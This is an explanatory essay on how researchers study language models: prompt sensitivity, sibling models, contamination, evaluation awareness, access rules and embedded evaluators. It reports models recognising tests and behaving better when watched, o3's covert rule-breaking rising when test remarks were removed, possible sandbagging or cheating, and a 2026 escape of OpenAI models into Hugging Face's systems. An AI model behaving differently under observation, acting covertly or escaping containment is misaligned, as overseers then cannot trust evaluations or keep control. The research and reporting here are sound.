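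Collecting more replies to the same 20 wordings hardly helps, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 20/0.5, or 40. Spreading the 1,000 replies over 100 wordings raises the effective sample size to about 182.

The researcher can also use every wording twice, with and without the claim to be a nurse, and compare the results within each wording. Suppose that with one wording, the model gives a dose in 90 per cent of replies when the user claims to be a nurse and 60 per cent otherwise, and that with another wording, the figures are 50 and 20 per cent. The claim adds 30 percentage points in both cases, so the 40-point difference between wordings cancels out. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) recommends such paired comparisons when researchers reuse the same questions.

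The correct sample size depends on the claim. For a claim about one exact prompt, 1,000 replies to that prompt are 1,000 observations. For a claim about how this model answers such questions in general, the sample counts as about 39. For a claim about language models, it counts as one, because a new wording still tests the same model. Testing a few models, such as the best one from each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, doesn't help much. Lin suggests at least 20 for the usual statistical methods that generalise across models, and regards results from fewer than five as essentially descriptions of the models tested.

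### How much the wording matters

The correlation of 0.5 was an assumption, but wording can strongly affect a model's answers. In one study Lin cites, GPT models appeared to have human-like moral preferences, though many of these reversed when other researchers changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". Small changes to the prompt could alter more than 70 per cent of a model's answers. In other work, formatting differences such as spacing and punctuation changed accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

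These results are extreme and come mostly from models that companies have since replaced. Lin reports that instruction tuning can make models less sensitive to surface features, though unevenly, so GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 may be less sensitive than GPT-4 but still affected.

In at least one task, the performance of more recent models still depends on the form of the request. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked 11 models for random numbers from 15 specified distributions. When a model wrote 1,000 numbers in one reply, the median pass rate on the statistical tests was 7 per cent. When it gave one number in reply to each of 1,000 separate requests, ten of the 11 models failed for every distribution. With separate requests, a model has no record of its earlier numbers, so it cannot balance them.

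A question's wording can also hide an ability. Lin describes a test in which GPT-4 read a story about a social blunder and had to judge whether the speaker had known something. It failed when asked "Did they know?" but succeeded when asked whether it was more likely that they knew or didn't know. Apparently, it had avoided committing to an answer without near certainty.

Some sensitivity is reasonable. A model told that a product costs $8 instead of $5 may infer that competitors' prices have risen too. In an experiment by Gui and Toubia, cited by Lin, this inference made simulated customers *more* likely to buy as the price began to rise. The claim to be a nurse likewise suggests a hospital, a prescription and a doctor nearby, any of which could make a model more willing to state a dose. A human pharmacist would draw similar conclusions. To separate the effect of the profession from that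 of the setting, the researcher has to vary both, for example by including a nurse asking at home about a relative.

Psychologists know that the wording and order of questions affect people's answers, so they routinely vary the order of questions and answer options to balance out its effects. Ong recommends the same for language models, but worries that if a model's answer shifts after a change that would not affect people, the model may have memorised a response instead of understanding the question. Researchers can also easily try dozens of wordings on a language model and report the one that gave a significant result.

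### Training the same model again

To find out whether a result is specific to one model, a researcher needs to test others of the same kind. Training starts from random weights and presents the text in a random order, and a seed determines both. Training again with a different seed produces a model with the same architecture and training material but different weights.

Sellam and colleagues (2022) described the MultiBERTs, 25 versions of Google's BERT that differed mainly in their random seeds. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) reported a larger experiment, with ten seeds for each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights.

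Siblings usually had similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests, but they often gave different answers to the same question. Cohen's kappa between siblings, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, settled at about 0.5. If models choose each of four options equally often, they agree on 25 per cent of questions by chance, and a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on about 62 per cent. One model's average score was therefore a fair guide to its siblings' scores, but its answer to a particular question was a much poorer guide to their answers, and the nurse experiment is about particular answers.

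Two of the 50 training runs had sudden jumps in training error and ended with unusually low accuracy. Both were among the ten largest models, so someone who had trained just one model of that size would have had a one in five chance of studying an outlier. Measurements of gender bias also varied widely between seeds, but van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the tests were unreliable and that the models' real biases differed less.

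They stopped at 410 million weights because of the cost of computing. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 7,000 times as many. Another team they mention trained ten models of 7 billion weights but has not published the intermediate checkpoints. Outsiders could not retrain a closed model even with unlimited money, because they lack its training data and code. The company has both, but it has little commercial reason to pay for training ten versions of a model when it can sell copies of one.

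Small models may offer some guidance, since measures of what the PolyPythias had learned about language followed very similar paths at all five sizes. It is unclear whether this holds up to trillions of weights, and after the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

A biologist who wants to know whether a result holds for a whole mouse strain, such as C57BL/6J, can easily order twenty mice. An outsider studying Claude Fable 5.2 can run as many copies as they like, but this is like having many copies of one mouse rather than twenty siblings.

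### Whether one individual is enough

Researchers who study people try to solve this problem by sampling from a population, though often not a very broad one. Trott notes in *Should psycholinguists use LLMs as "model organisms"?* that research on how people process language relies heavily on English-speaking university students in Western countries. Such a sample may not represent humanity, but it still includes many separate individuals.

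Experiments on monkeys are closer to those on language models, because they often use two or three animals and record from many neurons in each over months. If two monkeys both show an effect, it is probably not very rare, but even if only half of all monkeys had it, two chosen at random would both show it a quarter of the time. Testing both Claude and GPT-6 is not quite like testing two monkeys, because the models differ in architecture, data and training, and if their results differ, nobody outside the companies that made them can tell which of these is responsible.

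Sometimes, though, one individual is the right thing to study. What one particular mouse does affects nobody outside the laboratory, but Claude Fable 5.2 answers questions from a great many people. If it gives dangerous doses to anyone who claims to be a nurse, that matters whether or not a sibling trained from another seed would do the same. This aim fits Lin's advice that studies of a few models should restrict their conclusions to the models tested and generalise over questions drawn from a defined population.

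That moves the sampling problem from models to prompts. The effective sample size of 39 assumes that the 20 wordings are a random sample of the ways nurses ask about doses, which they are not if a researcher made them up. The best record of what nurses ask is in the company's logs, which outsiders normally cannot see. A hospital could collect questions from its own staff, with their permission, and would then have a sound basis for conclusions about that model in that hospital.

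Those conclusions last only as long as the model, which was typically 14 months for Anthropic's recently retired snapshots. Ong suggests that the field consider prioritizing research whose results will outlive the current models. But a scientist who wants to know how language models in general respond to claims of expertise would need sibling models, which nobody outside the companies can train.

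## Unknown training data and models that recognise a test

Sibling models would all share the same training text, and for a closed model nobody outside the company knows what it contains. A laboratory animal's history is short and mostly recorded. The mice that learned the wheel task had never seen it before their first session, so the experimenters could count the days each one needed. Psychologists cannot control a volunteer's past, but they can ask about it, and they often exclude people who have taken part in a similar study. A frontier model may have been trained on the test, its answers, the paper that introduced it and years of online argument about it.

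Researchers call the presence of test material in training data contamination. Suppose a model has seen a share $c$ of a test's questions and recalls all of those answers, and that it can work out a share $a$ of the rest. Its score is

$$s = c + (1-c)\,a$$

A score of 80 per cent could come from a model that has seen none of the questions and can solve 80 per cent of them, or from one that has seen half, gets all of those right, and can solve 60 per cent of the others. Someone with the training data could search it for the questions and estimate the share the model has seen, but an outsider has only the score.

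### Looking for a test in unseen data

The most direct way to check whether a model has seen a test is to ask it to recite the test. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions of this check. In the first, used by a public list called the LM Contamination Index, researchers name a dataset and ask the model to write out some of its items. In the second, they give the model the first part of an item and measure how closely its continuation matches the original. A close match on a long, odd sentence is good evidence that the model has seen it, though perhaps only as an example quoted in a paper. Failure to recite is weak evidence that the model has not seen the test, because some services filter out text that closely matches the training data, and a model can benefit from a question in training without being able to repeat it word for word.

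A subtler check uses log-probabilities. The questions in a test file are usually in no meaningful order, so a model that was not trained on the file should not tend to assign the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one. If a researcher compares the published order with 99 random shuffles, there is a 1 in 100 chance that it will be the most probable by luck alone. The check can miss contamination if the company shuffled the questions or collected them from scattered web pages. It also requires log-probabilities for the text of the prompt, which the leading closed models do not return.

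Researchers can also compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its training. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) cites evidence that GPT-4 did much worse on programming-contest problems that were not in its training data than its reported results suggested. If a model scored 80 per cent on old problems and 60 per cent on new ones, the formula would put $c$ at one half, provided the new problems were no harder.

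One way to keep the difficulty equal is to write a new test that closely matches an existing one. In 2024 a team at Scale AI did this for GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. Some open-weight models did noticeably worse on the new problems, while the leading closed models did about equally well on both sets. The closed models' results are reassuring, but they cover only one test and the models of that year. A matched test also works only while its questions stay private, since later models could train on published ones.

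Rewording the questions takes less work, but a drop in the score may come from memorisation or from the sensitivity to wording that language models show anyway. Even the company, which has all the training data, could underestimate $c$, because a paraphrased question easily evades a search for exact matches, as Millière and Buckner point out.

### Tests that leak through use

Testing a model can put the test material into a later model's training data. In 2023 OpenAI's policy allowed it to train on conversations from the ChatGPT website, though not on data sent through the API. Balloccu and colleagues therefore reviewed papers from ChatGPT's first year that tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. In 90 of the 212 relevant papers (about 42 per cent), the researchers had used the website. In total they had entered about 4.7 million examples from 263 datasets, sometimes with the correct answers. Balloccu and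 colleagues found no sign that any of the teams had opted out of training.

The total is rough, because they assumed that a paper had used the whole dataset unless it mentioned taking a sample. It also measures what OpenAI was free to train on, and outsiders do not know how much of that the company used. One study they cite found that ChatGPT improved after updates on tests researchers had already given it, but the updates might well have improved its results anyway. Most of the leaks date from before 1 March 2023, when OpenAI opened an API for ChatGPT. Use of the website fell quickly after that.

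Biologists have no equivalent problem, since a mouse that has learned a maze does not pass the route on to its offspring.

### What companies disclose about training data

If companies published their training data, or just a list of the tests they had found in it, much of this investigation would be unnecessary. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of disclosure. Twelve of these cover how the company acquired its training data, and five cover the data's properties, such as its size, its languages and whether outsiders can access it. The table gives the share of those indicators that each company satisfied.

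| Company | Model assessed | Data acquisition | Data properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3 | 8% | 0% |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 25% | 0% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 33% | 0% |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 33% | 20% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 17% | 20% |
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 100% | 100% |
| Average of all 13 | | 31% | 15% |

None of the 13 companies disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported results on. That includes IBM, whose overall score of 95 out of 100 was the highest in the index's history.

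The average overall score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. The score fell partly because Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the indicators and made others stricter. But companies also cooperated less, and only 30 per cent of those contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 per cent. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data. IBM's score suggests that a company can describe its data if it wants to, though IBM does not compete at the frontier.

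Even when a developer publishes a model's weights, researchers may not know what it was trained on. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

### How to measure whether a model recognises a test

A model that has read about a test may also recognise it later. Researchers call the ability to tell a test from ordinary use "evaluation awareness". *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) lists memory of well-known benchmarks and clues in the context among the things that give a test away. In the nurse experiment, a question about a maximum dose, with no patient and no reason for asking, looks more like a test than like a nurse at work. A model that notices this may give its most careful answer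 to everyone, and the experiment would then miss a difference that real nurses encounter every day.

Needham and colleagues (2025) made the first systematic measurement of how well models recognise tests. They showed nine frontier models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Success is usually measured by the AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. For example, if a model gives three test transcripts scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.4, and three real ones 0.6, 0.2 and 0, the test transcript scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. The best model reached 0.83 overall, and the highest result on transcripts of agents at work was 0.95. The human baseline was 0.92.

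*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 746 transcripts and 12 newer models. Each model answered up to five questions about a transcript, and the transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. Some questions were blunt and others indirect, such as whether a subtly wrong answer would harm anyone. Questions that worked well for one model could do little better than chance for another, so the team chose the best set for each model. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model in each closed family did best.

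The two studies used different transcripts, so their results don't establish a trend. Li and colleagues also found that the choice of transcripts strongly affects the scores. Every judge rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use than conversations with other models. Differences between the models that wrote the transcripts accounted for 11 per cent of the variation in scores, when they should have accounted for none, and this was enough to change the ranking of the judges.

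Asking a model whether a transcript comes from a test may itself suggest that it does. If this raises the scores of all transcripts equally, their order and the AUROC stay the same, but it may raise some scores more than others. Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound on unprompted recognition, because a model that cannot spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one unprompted. This reasoning holds only if the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested.

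A second approach is to read the model's reasoning and count how often it mentions being tested. Anthropic reported that this rate rose from 20 to 80 per cent over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the rate depends heavily on the test. Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deceptive behaviour, saw Claude Sonnet 3.7 mention evaluations in up to a third of some runs. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), a summary of a talk by Apollo's head, gives 1 to 2 per cent for the same model. Most outsiders can't count such remarks in the newest closed models, because the companies show them only summaries of the reasoning.

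A model can also register that it is in a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for this in the activations of six open-weight models. They reused 16 pairs of prompts from a 2025 study by Hua and colleagues. The two prompts in a pair differed in whether the model was talking to "a real user" or "an AI evaluator", and the team averaged the difference in activations:

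$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(a_i^{\text{user}} - a_i^{\text{evaluator}}\right)$$

Here $a_i$ is the list of activations at one layer for pair $i$, and $n$ is 16. Suppose a network has two units, and the average activations are (3, 1) for users and (1, 1) for evaluators. The difference is (2, 0), which points along the first unit. Along that direction, a new prompt with activations (2.6, 5) is closer to the user average, and one with (1.2, 5) is closer to the evaluator average.

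Activations from the best layer of each of the six models distinguished benchmark questions from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet on one benchmark, at least 93.9 per cent of each model's replies contained no sign that the model had noticed a test. The activations also correlated only weakly, at 0.19 or less, with whether a reply contained such a sign.

These results need some caution because benchmark questions differ from real conversations in style as well as purpose, so the measure may partly reflect style. More generally, information can be detectable in a model without the model using it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A sophisticated enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond makes no use of the word. To find out whether a model uses the information, an experimenter has to change that information and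 see whether the model's behaviour changes.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Apollo Research did such an experiment with OpenAI on o3, a reasoning model from 2025. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (Apollo Research, 2026) reports that the team edited the model's reasoning partway through a test and let it continue. When they removed remarks about being tested, the rate of covert actions (the model secretly breaking its instructions) rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such remarks, it fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. The starting rates differ, presumably because the model had already mentioned a test in the runs used for the first experiment but not in those used for the second. Both changes went in the expected direction, so the remarks probably had some effect of their own.

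Editing the reasoning misses anything the model doesn't write down, so developers also alter the activations, a technique called steering. Steering adds a multiple of a chosen direction to the activations at every step, whereas activation patching copies in values from another run. In the two-unit example, adding (1.4, 0) to the activations (1.2, 5) gives (2.6, 5), so the rest of the network receives the pattern of a conversation with a user. If the model then behaves worse, its good behaviour in the test depended partly on recognising the test.

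Anthropic suppressed internal directions associated with recognising a test in Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, and found some increase in certain kinds of misbehaviour. Its analysis of Mythos Preview also found unspoken awareness of being tested in 6.5 per cent of cases, while the model mentioned it in 0.8 per cent.

Steering can change a model's behaviour for reasons unrelated to whether it recognises a test. Heidari and colleagues found that adding large steering vectors made one model return empty replies. A careful experiment therefore compares the chosen direction with a random one of the same size. A direction associated with tests may also carry other information, such as that a scenario is fictional, and suppressing that information could change behaviour too.

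Other studies have found smaller effects. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. It also cites a study by Nayan and colleagues that found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. According to the system card, a report Anthropic published with Claude Sonnet 5, the model mentioned being tested much more often than earlier models did, but this awareness had "only modest behavioral effects" so far.

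Apollo Research goes further than the evidence when it argues that evaluators must now assume that models are always aware of being tested, and that this awareness materially affects every result obtained through prompts alone. Apollo is an outside evaluator asking for more access, while Anthropic has an interest in concluding that its own tests still work.

Some evaluators have stopped trusting particular tests. Anthropic did not report full results for scenarios that tempted Claude Haiku 4.5 to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone, because the model so often remarked that they were tests (system card, quoted in Willison 2025). Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model for the same reason.

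Outsiders cannot repeat any of these experiments on a closed model, because the API doesn't let them rewrite its reasoning or steer its activations. They can disguise a test better and see whether the replies change, but this changes the prompt as well as the model's awareness of being tested. The few exceptions are invited by the developer, such as the six evaluators in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), who are to spend four months inside OpenAI.

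### Volunteers who guess the purpose

Psychologists have worried about the same thing in people for decades. In 1962 the psychiatrist Martin Orne described giving volunteers 2,000 sheets of 224 additions each and telling them to keep working until he came back. He wanted a task so dull that people would refuse to continue, but the experimenter gave up after five and a half hours, before they did. Orne then had volunteers tear up each finished sheet, and they still carried on for hours. When he asked them about the task afterwards, they had usually found a purpose for it, such as a test of endurance. Volunteers work out what an experiment is about from cues, which Orne called its demand characteristics. He argued that most volunteers try to be good subjects, so they may behave as they think the experimenter hopes.

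A model that behaves well because it recognises a safety test would fit this description closely. Li and colleagues note that awareness of a test can also make behaviour worse, because actions in an obvious simulation have no consequences. A model that recognises a test of ability may underperform or look for ways to cheat.

Psychologists commonly hide the purpose of a study by deceiving volunteers, for example by telling them that a study of obedience is about memory. The equivalent for a model is a test that looks like ordinary use. In 2025, OpenAI researchers proposed taking a real conversation, removing the last reply and having the model under test write a new one. But when Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages this way, the original model's style in the earlier messages still affected how much the conversation looked like a test. The most realistic material is a company's recent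 traffic, which outsiders do not have. They can use public collections of conversations, but newer models may have trained on those.

Blinding is easier with models than with people. In a double-blind drug trial, neither the patients nor the doctors who examine them know who got the drug. A program that sends prompts cannot reveal the condition through a facial expression, and a model that receives the nurse prompt in a fresh conversation gets no information about the control prompt. The people who score the replies should still not know which prompt each one answers. However, blinding does not stop the model from recognising a test. If the claim to be a nurse makes a prompt look staged, the model will recognise the test more often in that condition, and a researcher may mistake the effect of that recognition for an effect of the profession.

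After a study, psychologists debrief their volunteers by explaining its real purpose and often asking what they had suspected. They can then separately analyse the results of people who guessed correctly. A researcher can also ask a model what it suspected, using a copy of the conversation so that the original is unchanged, but the model's answer may not describe what shaped its earlier reply.

Orne also used a check that did not require discarding any real volunteers' results. He described a procedure to people who had not been through it and asked how they would behave. If their guesses matched the real results, those results might reflect only guessing. The transcript questions of Li and colleagues closely resemble this check.

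A deception works on a person only once, and psychology students who have heard about one trick tend to expect another. A model retains no memory between conversations, so researchers can use the same trick on it repeatedly. But once they publish the trick, a description of it may enter the training data of later models, which may then recognise it.

### Tests made for another kind of subject

A test can also mislead when the subject has never seen it and suspects nothing. In the early 1900s, a Berlin horse called Clever Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. When the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask questions whose answers they did not know, Hans mostly failed. Questioners who knew the answer had leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, then straightened up without realising it when the count was right. Hans was skilled at reading people, but his correct answers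 made it look as if he could do arithmetic.

Tests can also underestimate an ability. The primatologist Frans de Waal describes how researchers believed for years that other primates were poor at recognising faces, because they had tested them on human faces. When Lisa Parr tested chimpanzees on chimpanzee faces, they did very well, and could even match mothers with their sons. Similarly, older language models often miscounted the letters in a word, partly because their input consists of tokens instead of letters, so the mistake revealed little about their ability to count.

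Tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, show how both mistakes can arise with a human test. In a classic version for children, a character sees a closed bag with the wrong label, and the child has to say what the character thinks is inside. According to Millière and Buckner, Kosinski found in 2023 that GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-olds on such tasks. Ullman then changed small details. In one of his versions, the bag is transparent and the character can see that it holds popcorn, but the model still answered that she believed the label. The classic tasks were almost certainly in GPT-3's training data.

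Even without contamination, a model might pass a test of theory of mind, and Ullman's variations on it, by a process quite different from reasoning about other minds. Psychologists accept such tests because they already have reasons to think that children who pass do so by reasoning about other minds. For example, the ability appears early in life and can vary independently of general intelligence. The problem is sharper with questionnaires. Ong cites a study that had ChatGPT fill in scales for empathy and autism and concluded that its empathic abilities were below average for healthy people. It is unclear whether such scores relate systematically to the text a model writes elsewhere.

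There is still a good case for using human tests on models. Psychologists have spent decades learning how people can pass their tests by a shortcut, and many of the controls they devised also apply to models. A person and a model can also be compared on the same task, even if they do it differently. Millière and Buckner add that the distinction between performance and competence applies to failures as well as successes. Linguists do not conclude from a slip of the tongue that a speaker lacks grammar, and a model's mistake need not prove that it lacks an ability. Ong regards success as better evidence than failure, because a newer model can soon overturn a claim that language models cannot do something. Successes still need checking, however, because a model may have used a shortcut, as Clever Hans did.

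Human tests seem more useful as a source of tasks than as ready-made measurements, because their scoring and interpretation have to be established again for language models. A questionnaire about caution, for example, would be informative about language models if those that scored high on it also refused more requests for doses. Testing that properly would require at least the twenty models that Lin recommends, and new questions that were not in any of their training data.

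## Permission to experiment: terms of use, restricted releases and special access

Psychologists need an ethics committee's approval before they run an experiment that deceives volunteers. No committee reviews experiments that deceive Claude to protect the model, but anyone running one needs an account and has to accept Anthropic's terms of use to get it. If Anthropic decides that they have broken those terms, it can close the account and end the experiment.

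### Whom the permission protects

The rules for research on people grew out of abuse. In 1947, American judges at the trial of Nazi doctors in Nuremberg set out ten principles for human experiments, the first of which was that the subject must freely consent. In the United States, an institutional review board now checks the risks to volunteers before most such research can begin. The board must have at least five members, including at least one from outside the institution.

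A mouse cannot consent to an experiment, so people decide for it. British law requires separate licences for the experimenter, the project and the laboratory. Before granting the project licence, the government weighs the likely harm to the animals against the expected benefit.

Approval can take months, and scientists complain about it. But once a committee has approved a study, it has no say over what the researchers find. The committee isn't wholly disinterested, since its university may want the grant or fear a scandal, but it doesn't sell the animals being studied.

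An AI company sells the model that researchers need its permission to study. Requiring permission protects the company's security and trade secrets, and some of its restrictions also protect the public from misuse. Restrictions can protect the company's reputation too, though companies don't give that as a reason. An outsider who is refused usually can't tell which of these reasons decided it. No ethics rule requires anyone to consider the model itself, although Anthropic thinks its models may have morally relevant preferences.

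Companies have also restricted research in biology. In 2009, 26 American insect scientists told the Environmental Protection Agency that they could not properly study genetically modified maize, because seed buyers had to sign agreements that forbade research. The seed industry soon agreed to let universities study varieties already on sale. Scientists who have seed also keep it if the company changes its mind, whereas those who use a model through an API can lose access.

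### What the terms forbid

None of the leading companies bans research on its models, and OpenAI and Anthropic have given some researchers free API credit. However, the companies' terms restrict some common kinds of experiment.

OpenAI's terms for individual users have long forbidden automatically extracting replies from ChatGPT. A researcher who writes a script to type the nurse prompts into the ChatGPT website a few hundred times therefore breaks the terms, even if the question is harmless. The API allows automation, but it isn't the product that most nurses use.

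The companies also forbid users to bypass safety measures, though Anthropic makes an exception for people it has authorised. Without such permission, a researcher would break this rule by testing whether a persistent user can talk a model into suggesting a dangerous dose.

Bans on reverse engineering could cover attempts to work out a model's size or recover its hidden reasoning. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also prohibit using a model's output to develop competing models. This could affect a doctoral student who wants to train a small open-weight model on Claude's replies, then study the copy's internals to learn about the original. The copy seems unlikely to compete with Claude, but a cautious university lawyer might still advise against making it.

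For most academics, a lawsuit is a remote risk, and account suspension is much more likely. Companies look for misuse partly with automated systems, and 500 differently worded questions about lethal doses look much the same whether they come from a pharmacologist or a poisoner. A researcher who is suspended halfway through an experiment is left with incomplete data, and the model may have changed by the time they regain access.

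In the winter of 2023–24 the film artist Reid Southen tested whether Midjourney, an image generator, would reproduce frames from well-known films. It often did. The company closed his account, and then another that he had opened to continue testing. One case can't show how often this happens, and there is no record of researchers who avoid a topic for fear of suspension. If many do, the most dangerous behaviour will be the least covered in published research.

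### The 2024 proposal for a safe harbour

In March 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, proposed legal and technical protections for researchers who evaluate AI systems or attack them to find weaknesses (red teaming). Software companies often promise not to sue people who look for security holes in good faith and report them responsibly. The legal safe harbour would extend that promise to research on how models behave. The technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts against unfair suspension. Companies could let universities or other independent bodies vet researchers in advance, or offer an independent appeal to anyone they suspend. More than 100 researchers signed an open letter in support.

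One objection is that criminals would call themselves researchers. The legal promise addresses this because it depends on what people did, including whether they disclosed a flaw responsibly. The technical promise is harder to protect from such abuse, because a company can learn how someone used a dangerous answer only after that person has received it. Vetting people in advance avoids this problem but favours those backed by a university.

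American law has done little to solve the problem. In 2020 a federal judge ruled that breaking a website's terms of use is not in itself a computer crime, in a case about researchers who wanted to test job sites for discrimination with fake profiles. Such a ruling does not make a company reopen a researcher's account. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for AI research from the law against breaking digital locks. It found that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the companies' control of their own platforms.

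Europe went further in its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. For models that pose the most serious risks, signatories promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access, and not to retaliate against them for testing or publishing if they meet certain conditions, such as not deliberately disrupting the service. But the company sets the criteria for choosing these evaluators, so the code does much less for a doctoral student with an ordinary account. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues again argued for wider protection in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), and proposed a standard form for reporting flaws.

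### Models available by application, and models never released

Some models are unavailable even to people who follow every rule. Only organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. This is unfortunate for experimenters, because Mythos has the same weights as Claude Fable 5.2, which makes the two almost ideal to compare. Sending the nurse prompts to both would show how much Fable's extra safeguards affect the replies. A hospital research group might get permission to do this, but a linguist or social psychologist probably would not.

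Governments can also block access to a model. *Anthropic Employees and Industry Experts Allege Trump's Model Meddling is Targeted* (Caffier, 2026) describes a de facto federal ban on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that began on Friday 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out. Researchers who had planned a study for that month could not have foreseen the interruption. Anthropic has since released newer versions of both models.

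Companies use other models only internally. Outsiders rarely learn much about these, though selected evaluators have tested some. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave the non-profit its most capable internal models, with their raw reasoning, and information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose in the public report.

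Most earlier outside testing focused on models about to go on sale. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models before release, according to its *strengthening safety with external testing*. For GPT-5, it arranged tests of skills such as planning laboratory work and attacking computer systems, and tests of whether the model deceived people or undermined oversight.

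### Why companies restrict access

A thief could carry a model's weights out on a few hard drives. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without paying for its training and can train away its safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024), a study from the research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways an attacker might steal weights, several of which exploit people with legitimate access. Each visiting researcher therefore adds a little to the risk of theft, which is less of a concern with laboratory mice because they are worth much less to a thief.

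A rival can copy a model without access to its weights by collecting the model's replies in bulk and training its own model on them, a practice known as distillation. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen signs that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models.

Precise measurements can also reveal parts of a network. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. That layer turns a list of internal activations $h$ into the scores $z$ of all the tokens in the vocabulary:

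$$z = Wh$$

Here $W$ is the layer's table of weights. The vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, but $h$ is much shorter, so the scores cannot vary freely. For example, a model might have a vocabulary of *mat*, *sofa* and *roof* and only two activations, $h_1$ and $h_2$. If *mat* scores $h_1$, *sofa* scores $h_2$ and *roof* scores $h_1 + h_2$, the score of *roof* is always the sum of the other two. Someone who collects the scores for several prompts will notice that two numbers determine all three, and so learn how many activations the layer receives. With more work, they can recover $W$ itself, up to a change in how the activations are labelled and combined.

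The team had OpenAI's approval and deleted the stolen weights. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response to the attack, which relied on log-probabilities and logit bias. A linguist could use the same two features to measure whether a model prefers *leaves* to *water* as a filling for a sweater. A company can't easily offer them to linguists while withholding them from competitors unless it knows who its users are.

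The risk of misuse is a stronger reason to restrict some kinds of access than others. Removing the safeguards from a model that could help someone make a pathogen is risky. Reading the probability a model assigns to the word *leaves* seems much less likely to hurt anyone, and the companies' main argument for restricting that kind of access is that it could help others copy their models.

### A promise of desks and badges

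One way to reconcile secrecy with outside research is to let outside researchers work within the company. Interest in this grew in 2026, after OpenAI's models escaped containment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigated the incident. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught it, because it arose much earlier in development. The paper adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, such as whether its monitors cover every use and how staff respond to alarms.

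Anthropic was the first to pledge embedded evaluators with an employee's level of access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same on 12 September. Evaluators would have "employee-like access", with desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish what they found. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that the company had become vaguer ten days later. OpenAI said that it might bring evaluators into its offices for the most sensitive work, but it named no partners and set no terms.

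On the same day, OpenAI published four areas it wanted assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle gives the company time to fix a problem before the assessors publish it. Computer security researchers have long accepted such delays, and Google's bug-hunting team normally gives other companies 90 days. A delay makes sense when criminals could exploit the flaw. But models are available for only a short time, and delaying a scientific finding about a model's behavior uses up part of it. Readers who then want to check the finding may get a version that no longer behaves that way.

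OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* finally named the four assessors on 16 November and set out rules for secure on-site work, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes much of the detail in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it is to examine | Announced access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and staff |
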